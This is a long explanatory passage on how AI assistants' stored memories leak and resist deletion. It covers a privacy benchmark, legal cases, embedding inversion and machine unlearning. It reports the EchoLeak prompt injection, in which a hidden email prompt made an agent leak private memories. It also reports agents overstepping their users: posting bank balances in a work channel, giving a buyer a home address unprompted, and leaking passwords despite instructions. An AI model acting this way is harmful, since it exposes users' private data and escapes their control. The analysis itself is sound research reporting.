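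Removing a planted note may not undo its effects if the agent has already built on it. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent developed new procedures from harmful stored ones. Deleting the originals recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

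## How stored memory reaches people it was not meant for

An assistant that has a record of Ruth's depression can reveal it by mentioning it to the wrong person. A thief, an employee, a court or the company's next owner can also read the record directly. Exposure is the chance that stored information reaches someone it was not meant for, together with the harm if it does. Ruth's seat preference is as easy to leak as her depression, but its exposure is far lower because almost nobody could use it against her.

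### When passing on a fact is wrong

Ruth's dentist should know about her penicillin allergy, and a psychiatrist who treats her should know about her depression, but her landlord should know about neither. Labelling each fact "private" or "public" can't capture this, because whether a fact should be shared depends on who would receive it.

Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes these norms as dependent on people's roles and the purpose of the exchange.

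The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared. When Ruth's GP refers her to a psychiatrist, the GP may mention her depression so that the psychiatrist can treat her. If the GP told her employer instead, that would break the norm. The psychiatrist would also break it by using the referral to sell her a course on happiness, even though the sender, recipient and information are the same.

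The theory works best where customs are settled. People broadly agree on what a doctor may tell an employer, but no custom yet covers what an agent that reads Ruth's email may tell an airline's booking agent.

### What assistants put in messages

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this theory. It uses ten invented users with an average of 147 attributes each, such as an income of $72,000 or mild high blood pressure. The attributes cover nine areas of life, including health, money, legal matters and relationships. Each user has about 46 tasks. In each task, the model receives the user's whole list of attributes and has to write a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan officer or a landlord.

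To decide which facts belonged in which message, the researchers had GPT-5 label every pairing of a fact and a task. It did so ten times in each of three roles: someone very private, a pragmatist, and someone who hardly cares about privacy. A pairing counted only if all the roles agreed. On average, each message needed about 7 facts and should have left out 84. The other 56 or so did not count.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts that each message stated in full, ignoring hints. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is based on the facts that at least one task should leave out. It is the share of those facts that the model disclosed at least once in such a task, over five attempts at each task. A typical fact has more than a hundred chances to leak.

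| Model | Violation rate (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the information its recipients needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between discretion and usefulness. The table only partly supports this, since GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B and leaked far fewer unnecessary ones.

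Some of the leaks would have harmed the user. One message to a landlord revealed that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. Another, to emergency room staff, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. More often, the model chose the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, and disclosed 14% of those the office didn't need at least once.

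The errors also build up with use. After one task per user, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. After 40 tasks it had disclosed 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task, 25.1%. If a fact has a chance p of leaking in any one message, its chance of leaking at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming the messages are independent. With p at 2%, a fact has a 55% chance of having leaked after 40 messages.

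GPT-5's leaks were less random than this formula assumes. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five attempts would have raised the leak rate from 9.6% to about 40%, but it rose only to 25%. Some facts must therefore leak more often than others. But the same prompt still produced different leaks on different attempts, so Ruth couldn't check one draft and assume that the next would be safe.

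Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced violations but also reduced completeness, because the model wrote less. Larger Qwen models did better than small ones, but only up to a point. A version of Qwen that reasons before answering leaked less than one that doesn't, with almost no loss of completeness. Adding facts that were inappropriate for a task, while keeping the number of necessary facts the same, steadily increased leaks without improving the messages.

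Training can make a model much better or much worse at withholding what it should. According to *It Takes Two* (2026), after 48 tasks a small Qwen model disclosed about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, while a version with special training stayed below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that further training meant to make a model more helpful can lead it to volunteer sensitive memories, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

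These percentages do not measure how often real assistants embarrass their users. The users were synthetic, GPT-5 was both the source of the labels and one of the models tested, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Each model also received all 147 facts with every task, which made leaks more likely than if it had searched for relevant notes. But the test may understate other risks, because the judge did not count hints and the models only wrote text. An agent with access to Ruth's accounts could send the message before she read it.

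### Agents that told the wrong people

*Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an AI agent posted its user's personal bank balances in his company's executive Slack channel, under his own name, in autumn 2026. The user was Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, and the agent was a Grok Bot from Elon Musk's AI company. The post, a "monthly financial audit", listed his spending, down to drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the agent apologised and went to delete the post.

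Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several people at once, counts every fact as visible to people who shouldn't see it whenever all the users share a single agent. In other designs, many of the leaked facts were appropriate for the task but reached the wrong user. The balances in Mac's case may have come directly from his linked bank account and not from a stored note, so the incident shows the danger of mixing home and work more clearly than the danger of memory.

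After Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, asked Meta's agent Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, a stranger arrived at his house late at night. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse had agreed to a sale, given the buyer Robb's home address and then told the buyer that Robb was there, all without his knowledge. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

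Contextual integrity helps to locate the mistake. The fact and the recipient were both right, because a buyer who collects a keyboard needs the seller's address. But a seller normally decides when to give out the address and knows when to expect someone, and Muse's message did not meet that condition. A filter that only checked for sensitive facts going to unsuitable people could have let the message through.

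Outsiders can also draw out stored information by asking for it. Researchers have shown that carefully worded questions can make an agent repeat earlier users' requests from its memory. An attacker can also hide the question in something the agent reads. *AI Agents and Memory*, a report from the think tank New America, describes EchoLeak, in which a prompt hidden in an email made an agent leak private information from earlier conversations. The agent had treated the new request and the old memories as a single context.

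Telling an agent to keep secrets is weak protection. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry. The agent posted passwords and whole chat histories in a WhatsApp group and on a public website, despite explicit instructions never to share them.

### People who can open the store

A thief who copies an assistant's stored memory gets all of it at once. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. An intrusion at Anthropic in 2026 was more limited. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that researchers at the startup Cathedral used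 AI agents to get in through third-party business software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached business contact details and some basic account records, but said they had not reached users' conversations.

A company's employees and contractors may have access to user data through their work. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that contractors who checked the quality of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard confidential medical details. Access can also widen by accident. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta's rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026), an engineer at Meta followed advice that a colleague's AI agent had posted unprompted, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for nearly two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

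The police can demand records from the company instead of from the user. In 2025, US federal agents investigating a child abuse website used a search warrant to obtain a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI. *Forbes* called it the first known warrant of its kind.

Advertisers don't usually need to see a stored fact to benefit from it. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see, though not in the European Union, the UK or South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who talks about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation this way. But advertisers can still learn about the people who click. If a company pays to reach people who seem to be planning a move, it learns that anyone who clicks its advertisement is probably planning one.

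Finally, stored data can change owners. The genetic testing company 23andMe had data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder then bought the business for $305 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Customers could ask 23andMe to delete their data, but they had no vote on who bought the company.

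### ChatGPT's logs in court

The best-documented case of a court ordering access to an assistant's records began as a copyright dispute. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI on its articles. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs because they could show how often the assistant reproduced its work.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted themselves, but not the versions of ChatGPT for large businesses and universities. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Someone with no part in the lawsuit could therefore delete a conversation about depression that summer, and OpenAI would still keep it.

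OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses reduces the risk to users, but the details in a long conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

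In July 2026, the news organisations asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports. They allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools for searching its training data and ChatGPT's outputs, and that it deleted conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A French report, *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti*, says OpenAI is accused of deleting billions of records despite a duty to preserve them. On November 2, the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

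Deleting data to protect a user can look like destroying evidence to someone suing the company. A provider that routinely kept less from the start would have less to hand over and less to explain. The order covered conversation logs, which are also used to build memory profiles.

Legal privilege lets people keep some communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that conversations with ChatGPT have no such protection, and argued that they should. Two rulings from February 2026 applied existing protections to AI conversations and reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could use a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers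 had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan let a plaintiff who was representing herself withhold her ChatGPT material because she had prepared it for her lawsuit.

The two decisions deal with different facts, and neither binds other courts. Both concern legal work, and neither would stop a court from ordering Ruth or her assistant's provider to produce what she wrote about her depression if it were relevant to a case.

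### What a stolen record can cost

The Finnish company Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across the country. In 2018 an intruder copied its poorly protected patient database, which included therapists' notes on what patients had said in sessions. Nearly two years later, an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoins from the company, worth about €450,000 at the time, and began publishing patients' records online in batches.

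When the company did not pay, the extortionist wrote to the patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each within a day, or €500 after that, to keep their notes private. The database covered about 33,000 people, and more than 20,000 of them reported a crime to the police. Some paid, but they could not get back the copies that were already circulating.

Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021, and the Finnish data protection authority later fined it €608,000. In April 2024 a district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the break-in and of more than 20,000 attempts at extortion, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He denied the charges and appealed.

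The theft caused so much harm because the notes were intimate and had names attached. Patients couldn't change what they had told a therapist about their marriage the way they could change a leaked password. An assistant's store could hold similar material for far more people, often in their own words instead of a clinician's summary. The damage can also appear late, because a patient who had forgotten about the clinic could receive the email years after finishing therapy.

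### What a doctor must do and an assistant's company need not

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and the companies that handle records for them. It generally does not cover a consumer assistant, even when the user types in a diagnosis that the law would protect in a hospital's records.

| | Doctor's record in the US | Consumer assistant's record in the US |
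|---|---|---|
| Main rules | HIPAA, state law and professional discipline | The company's own policy, consumer protection law and some state privacy laws |
| Use for advertising | Usually requires the patient's written permission | Depends mostly on the company's policy |
| Use in court | Federal courts protect talks with a psychotherapist; most states protect some talks with doctors | No established privilege |
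| Gossip by staff | A clinician can lose the licence to practise | An employee can lose the job |

Consumer law still offers some protection. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission made BetterHelp, an online counselling service, pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' details with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep them private. The regulator could act because BetterHelp had broken its promise, so it would have had a harder case against a company that had promised little. A Washington State law goes further by requiring consent for many uses of health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

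The gap is narrower in Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection whether a clinic or an AI company holds it. Doctors also have a duty of professional secrecy that the AI company's staff do not have.

Even the stricter privacy rules are hard to apply to personal agents. New America points out that the GDPR requires companies to use data only for purposes they have specified, but an agent combines data from many services in ways nobody specified beforehand. A single request can set off actions at dozens of services that the user never sees, so it is hard to say what the user agreed to. The law also requires companies to collect only the data a task needs, but an agent works better with more.

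These protections don't make the doctor's record safe. HIPAA permits disclosure under a court order, and Vastaamo's therapists had strict duties of confidentiality while the company left their notes poorly secured against theft. A duty of confidentiality restrains only the people who owe it, not intruders, though fines may persuade a company to pay for better security.

### Why exposure grows

The formula for repeated messages also applies to years. If a provider has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes its users' records, a fact it keeps for 20 years has an 18% chance of being exposed. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate for any of these companies, but any constant risk adds up in the same way. The store also grows over time, so a later breach reveals more than an earlier one.

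The harm a stored fact could do can change with the person's circumstances. A note that Ruth once had depression may seem harmless while she works in a bookshop but matter a great deal if she applies for a pilot's licence.

Combination adds to the risk in a different way, because items that reveal little separately can reveal a diagnosis together. Suppose another user's store contains these three notes:

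> Has a blood test every three months.
>
> Can't take ibuprofen.
>
> Keeps salt intake steady.

Millions of people could have written any one of the user's messages about getting regular blood tests, avoiding ibuprofen, or keeping salt intake steady. Together the messages suggest lithium, because people who take it should do all three. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the messages hint at a diagnosis even though the user never mentioned the drug or the illness.

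Bayes' rule shows how quickly such clues add up. It multiplies the starting odds by how much commoner each clue is among people who take the drug than among people who don't:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Suppose one person in 500 takes lithium, and each note is ten times as common among those people as among everyone else. One note raises the probability that the user takes lithium from 0.2% to about 2%. All three raise it to about 67%, if the notes are independent clues. The numbers are invented, and real clues overlap, which would lower the result. But the user would probably have approved each note on its own, so asking permission for every item does not prevent this kind of disclosure.

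The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of stored items. Ten items form 45 pairs, and the 147 attributes of an average CIMemories user form 10,731. Most pairs reveal nothing, but there are too many for any user to check.

An agent's actions can also reveal personal information. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tests whether an observer can infer a person's profile from an agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. In the study, agents use real tools to carry out tasks for simulated users with realistic combinations of attributes, and the researchers try to infer those attributes from the record of calls. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents a benchmark for the related risk of private information emerging across separate sessions.

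In an example from New America, an agent might infer someone's health from a calendar entry and pass the conclusion to an unrelated service. A rule against storing health information would not block a weekly entry that read "Thursday 4 pm, Dr Lind", although anyone could look up what Dr Lind treats.

### What people leave unsaid

A stored record can help only with what people are willing to disclose. In a US government survey from 2011 and 2012, 12% of nearly 4,000 adults said they had withheld information from a health professional because they worried about the security of their records. In a 2014 analysis of the answers, Israel Agaku and colleagues found that people who felt they had little say over how others used their records were more likely to have withheld information.

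In a 2018 report on two surveys with more than 4,500 American respondents in total, Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues found that 61% of one group and 81% of the other had kept something relevant from a clinician, such as not taking a medicine as prescribed. They most often did so to avoid being judged or lectured, rather than from fear of exposure. Surveys like these depend on people admitting what they hid, and they can't show whether better security would have led anyone to disclose more.

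Users who worry about who might read an assistant's memory are more likely to withhold sensitive facts than harmless ones. Ruth has no reason to hide her penicillin allergy or her preference for aisle seats, but if she has this worry, she will leave out her depression. The assistant would then lack that fact when she asks about her sleep, even if nobody ever breaks into its memory.

Some people may tell software more than they would tell a person. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people answered personal questions from a human-like figure on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the figure were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Someone who dreads a lecture from a doctor might likewise tell an assistant more, provided they also believe nobody will read the conversation afterwards.

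## What deletion removes and what it leaves

Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to delete every record of her depression. She mentioned her treatment once, in a chat about sleep, with memory and model training both switched on, and her agent later used that information when booking her an appointment. What she said may now be stored in seven places, and no single button deletes it from all of them.

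The table shows what happens to it in ChatGPT. The retention periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the company's help page on memory.

| Copy | What Ruth can do | How long it can last after that | How she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat | Delete it | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | It leaves her history at once, but she can't see the servers |
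| The memory item | Delete it separately | Up to 30 days in logs | Read the list of saved memories |
| The memory profile | Correct it, or delete it and turn memory off | It can return while any source remains | Read the summary, which may omit details |
| The embedding | Nothing directly | OpenAI gives no period | She can't |
| Logs and backups | Wait | Usually up to 30 days | She can't |
| The message her agent sent | Ask the recipient to delete it | As long as the recipient likes | Ask the recipient |
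| A model trained on the chat | Turn off training on future chats | As long as the model exists | Question the model, which proves little |

### The chat, the note and the profile

If Ruth deletes the chat on 5 December, OpenAI should have removed it from its systems by 4 January. Anthropic also promises to remove deleted Claude chats from its back end within 30 days. In 2025 it began keeping chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, but the 30-day rule still applies to chats they delete. Both companies keep some material longer to meet legal duties or deal with misuse, and a court can override the schedule, as one did in the *New York Times* case.

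OpenAI also makes an exception for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Ruth's sentence could therefore stay on file without her name. Removing her name gives her some protection, but it also means she can't find or delete that copy.

In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google said that it kept chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, because it stored those copies separately from the user's account. Meta tells people who delete all their Meta AI chats that they will "no longer see" them, but that wording does not establish whether Meta also deletes the chats from its servers.

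Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory item that ChatGPT made from it. If a user deletes only the chat, the saved memory has no expiry date. If the user deletes the memory item itself, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) drew attention to memories that outlast their chats, but its headline is misleading in claiming that the memory summary can survive for 30 more days. A separate 30-day limit applies to what ChatGPT has learned from past chats, and it starts when the user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to those chats.

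The profile is harder to clear because ChatGPT can write it again. Ruth can delete the summary and turn memory off, but her old chats remain. If she turns memory on again next year, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. She therefore has to remove the sources as well: the saved item, regular and archived chats, any file that mentions the treatment, and any connected app that contains it. A letter from her clinic may remain after she deletes the chat where she uploaded it, because ChatGPT can save files separately. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from fetching new messages, but according to OpenAI it doesn't delete earlier chats that used her email.

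*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a secret survives in a summary after someone deletes the original. The researchers planted codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories from LongMemEval, had the software summarise the chats, and then deleted the codes only from the chats. When they questioned the assistant, it revealed the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, the same rate as before the deletion. Rewriting the summaries, deleting them or redacting the code in them each reduced the rate to zero.

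The deletion test used only 50 histories and two fairly small models, and 20% is probably too low for a fact like Ruth's. The summarising program had already dropped most of the random codes, which are of little use in a summary, but summaries are meant to record facts like "had treatment for depression". Her fact could also survive as "has struggled with her mood", which a test for exact matches would count as a successful deletion.

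Users can test deletion with the same method. Ruth could tell her assistant a made-up code, delete the chat and the memory item, wait a month and ask for the code in a new chat. If the assistant produces it, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, she learns much less, because the code could still be in a log that the model never reads.

### "Forget" buttons that hide

An assistant can stop mentioning a fact without deleting it. ChatGPT has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes it less likely to mention something without deleting the source. Meta warns that Meta AI may keep mentioning a detail after the user deletes it if the detail came up in recent chats.

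Personal agents usually let users request deletion in conversation. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from the research institute Mila published on WebWire, cites an investigation that found one personal agent's "Forget" hides messages from the user but doesn't erase them. The release names neither the agent nor the investigators, so it isn't evidence against Muse or any other particular product.

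Glama's *mem_forget* documents a real example of this design, a command in a memory program called SAME that marks a note as suppressed. Ordinary searches then skip the note, but it still appears if someone explicitly asks for it. Hiding makes sense for facts that are merely out of date, such as a former address. Ruth wants something different, but an assistant with only one "forget" command may treat both requests alike.

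*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mila and the software organisation Mozilla, tested how well memory systems carry out deletion requests. The researchers gave each system a series of facts and then asked it, in ordinary language, to delete one. They counted a deletion as successful only if the agent had known the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterwards. The researchers' own system, MilaMem, succeeded on 47 of 100 requests and Letta on 19. Three other systems never succeeded.

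Some of the failures come from how the test was set up. Mem0 can delete a record when a program supplies its identifier, but the test's connection to Mem0 did not make that function available. Another system, HippoRAG 2, deletes a passage only if the request contains the passage's exact text. A commercial product with a proper delete button could do much better.

The 47 successes are also weaker than they look, because they show only that the agent stopped mentioning something. MilaMem "deletes" a memory by hiding it from search, but the text stays in a raw log, so a thief who copied the log could still read what Ruth had deleted. MilaMem then reports which memories it has hidden, but the report doesn't confirm that it found every other mention of the same fact.

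### Why an embedding is not anonymous

Software that searches memory by meaning may also store Ruth's note as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. People can't read those numbers, so a company that deletes the text but keeps the embedding might think it has deleted the fact.

Someone with a copy of the embeddings can still test guesses by searching them as the assistant's software does. For example, an intruder can run "had treatment for depression" through the same embedding model and check whether the result is close to anything in the stolen file. A few thousand such guesses would cover most common diagnoses.

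Researchers have also recovered text without guessing at particular facts. In 2020 Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding. Three years later John Morris and colleagues trained a model to propose a text, embed it, compare that embedding with the target, and correct the text, repeating the process many times. The model reproduced 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen English words) exactly. In a test on real hospital notes with made-up names, it recovered 89% of the full names.

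Longer texts are harder to reconstruct. With passages four times as long and a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, fewer than one in ten were recovered word for word. But a memory item is usually a single short statement, which is easier to recover. Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the numbers prevented most accurate reconstructions and barely affected search. An attacker who knows about the noise might be able to train a model to reconstruct text despite it.

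An earlier method for recovering text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, needed access to the model that had produced them. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues removed that requirement by learning to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. For some pairs of models, they could extract information from up to 80% of a set of documents without seeing the text.

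A provider therefore has to delete the embedding together with the note. In the test with the planted codes, the simplest kind of deletion scrubbed the text but left the old embedding in place. Chen and colleagues did not try to recover the codes from the embedding, so a fact could count as deleted in their test and still exist there. Many embedding databases first mark an entry as deleted and erase it later, when they rebuild the index. Only the provider, or an auditor with access to its storage, can tell whether the entry has been erased.

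### Logs, backups and messages

Providers keep logs to investigate faults and misuse, and backups in case a system fails. They normally let a backup expire on schedule instead of opening it to remove one line. These delays can add up. For business customers, OpenAI's backups may hold a file for up to 30 more days after it leaves the user's library.

Temporary chats avoid some of these copies because they don't create or update memories. OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, and Google keeps Gemini's for up to three days. Using a temporary chat also doesn't remove anything Ruth has already said in an ordinary one.

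The provider has no control over the message Ruth's agent sent. If the agent told a psychiatrist's receptionist that Ruth had had depression, that statement is now in the clinic's inbox and probably in her medical record, which the clinic may have a legal duty to keep. If Ruth deletes the agent's copy, she can lose her own record of what it told people, which makes the remaining copies harder to trace.

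Information can also leak through systems that people don't usually think of as storage. In October 2026 the security researchers Claroc found about 6,800 addresses of shared Muse conversations, with the conversation titles in them, in the internet's public directory of site names. According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), Meta suspended the feature and 40 pages tested afterwards no longer opened, but their addresses stayed in the directory. A title such as "coming off antidepressants" would reveal a good deal even if the page no longer opened.

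### What happens in a trained model

Loomba and Leong point out that a company can search for a stored note it wants to delete. It couldn't search a trained model's weights for Ruth's chat in the same way, because training on the chat would change billions of numbers very slightly, and every other text in the training data changes the same numbers.

It is uncertain whether the model could ever reproduce her sentence. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some included names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document. Later experiments showed that models are far more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the training data. A single remark from Ruth is therefore unlikely to have been memorised, but nobody can inspect the weights and confirm that it has gone.

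In exact retraining, the company removes Ruth's chat from the training data and trains a new model from the beginning, so the chat can't have influenced it. This takes too much computing to do for individual requests. Training Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, took about 184,000 hours of graphics processor time, and today's leading models take far more.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster form of exact removal in 2021. They divide the training data into parts, called shards, train one model on each and combine the models' answers by a vote. Deleting Ruth's chat then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. The method also saves checkpoints during training, so retraining can start from just before the chat appeared. On two fairly simple tasks, the method made removal 4.6 and 2.5 times faster than full retraining.

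The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If S is the number of shards and K deletion requests fall on them at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ.

With 20 shards, a single deletion request affects 5% of them, ten requests affect 40%, and 100 requests affect more than 99%. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to retrain almost everything each time it processed a batch of requests. The method also works poorly for large language models, because each part learns from only a fraction of the data.

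Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich made an early attempt at this with Llama 2 7B. They identified expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books, worked out what a model unfamiliar with the books would have written instead, and trained the model on those generic replacements. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, and afterwards the model no longer seemed to recognise the characters.

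Aengus Lynch and colleagues examined the same model in 2024 and found instead that it answered direct questions about the books roughly as well as the original. The extra training had mostly changed how the model continued a story, and it had also damaged some of its knowledge of related subjects.

### Knowledge that comes back

The ideal for approximate unlearning is easy to state:

a model trained on everything, then made to forget x ≈ a model trained on everything except x.

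Testers can check what deletion removed by comparing the model with one trained without the deleted data. Training that second model is usually too expensive, so testers look for signs that the knowledge remains. They ask about it in different ways, or train the first model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns.

In a 2025 experiment with programs that classify images, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues compared models that had unlearned certain images with a model that had never seen them. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images fell to about 50%. The researchers then trained the models further, using only images the models were supposed to remember, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The model that had never seen those images stayed at 50% after the same training. The knowledge must have survived the unlearning, because the extra training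 could not have supplied it.

That control is important because, as Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, some tests introduce so much new information that they may teach the model again what it had unlearned. They also found that results vary a great deal from task to task. Many tests add invented facts to a finished model and then try to remove them. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that this method errs in the other direction, making unlearning look more robust than it is for facts a model learned in its original training.

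Compression can restore unlearned knowledge without any training. Companies often store each weight with less precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49. If the nearest available value is 0.5, compression rounds both to 0.5 and cancels the change. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after 4-bit compression. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* points out that a developer can test the full model, find no trace of the knowledge, and then release a compressed copy that still contains it.

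Larger changes to the weights resist this better but can do more damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for harmless questions that the original models could answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of them. The researchers chose these questions to expose gaps, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures, but standard tests had missed the gaps altogether.

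An approach from 2025 looks more promising. Bruce Lee and colleagues found that knowledge returns much less easily if a partly scrambled copy of the model is trained on the unlearned model's answers. The copy learns to imitate what the unlearned model does, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the model still has but no longer shows. In their experiments, this was as robust as retraining without the unwanted data and took 60–80% of the computing. That is a large saving for a company that wants to remove dangerous knowledge once, but it is still far too much computing to remove one sentence about Ruth.

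Even perfect unlearning might not give Ruth what she wants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) describes fundamental mismatches between unlearning methods and what people want them to achieve. A model that never saw her chat could still guess from her questions about sleep and her list of medicines that she has depression.

In practice, her best protection is that OpenAI replaces its models. If it trains the next model without the deleted chat, the chat's influence ends when OpenAI retires the old model. This protection fails if the new model is trained on the old one's output or on the de-identified copy of her chat. She cannot check whether either has happened.

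### Memories in a model's own weights

No major assistant is known to store an individual user's memories in model weights, but researchers have tried it. In 2024, Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues gave each user a small set of add-on weights trained on that user's history, and left the shared model unchanged.

The usual technique replaces a large grid of weights W with

W + B × A,

where B and A are two thin grids that together contain far fewer numbers. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. Thin grids with a width of 8 hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The provider trains only those, stores them in a file for that user, and loads the file when the user starts a conversation.

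This would make some deletions much easier. If Ruth closed her account, the provider could delete her file and the shared model would be exactly as it was before she joined. To remove only her depression, the provider would have to train a new file without it, which takes little compute for one person's data. However, it would need the rest of her history to do that, which would give it a reason to keep all her old chats. Ruth would also lose the ability to read her memory and cross out a line about depression, because the file would be a list of 65,536 numbers.

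### Destroying the key

A provider can also make a fact unreadable without finding every copy. It encrypts Ruth's note before storing it, so anyone without the key sees only meaningless characters. When she asks for deletion, it destroys the key. Copies of the note may remain in backups, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can recover the text by trying them all.

NIST, the US standards institute, accepts destroying the encryption key as a way to erase data under certain conditions. The provider must have encrypted the data from the start, because any unencrypted copy made earlier would remain readable. It must also destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party, because a key backed up along with the data can still decrypt it.

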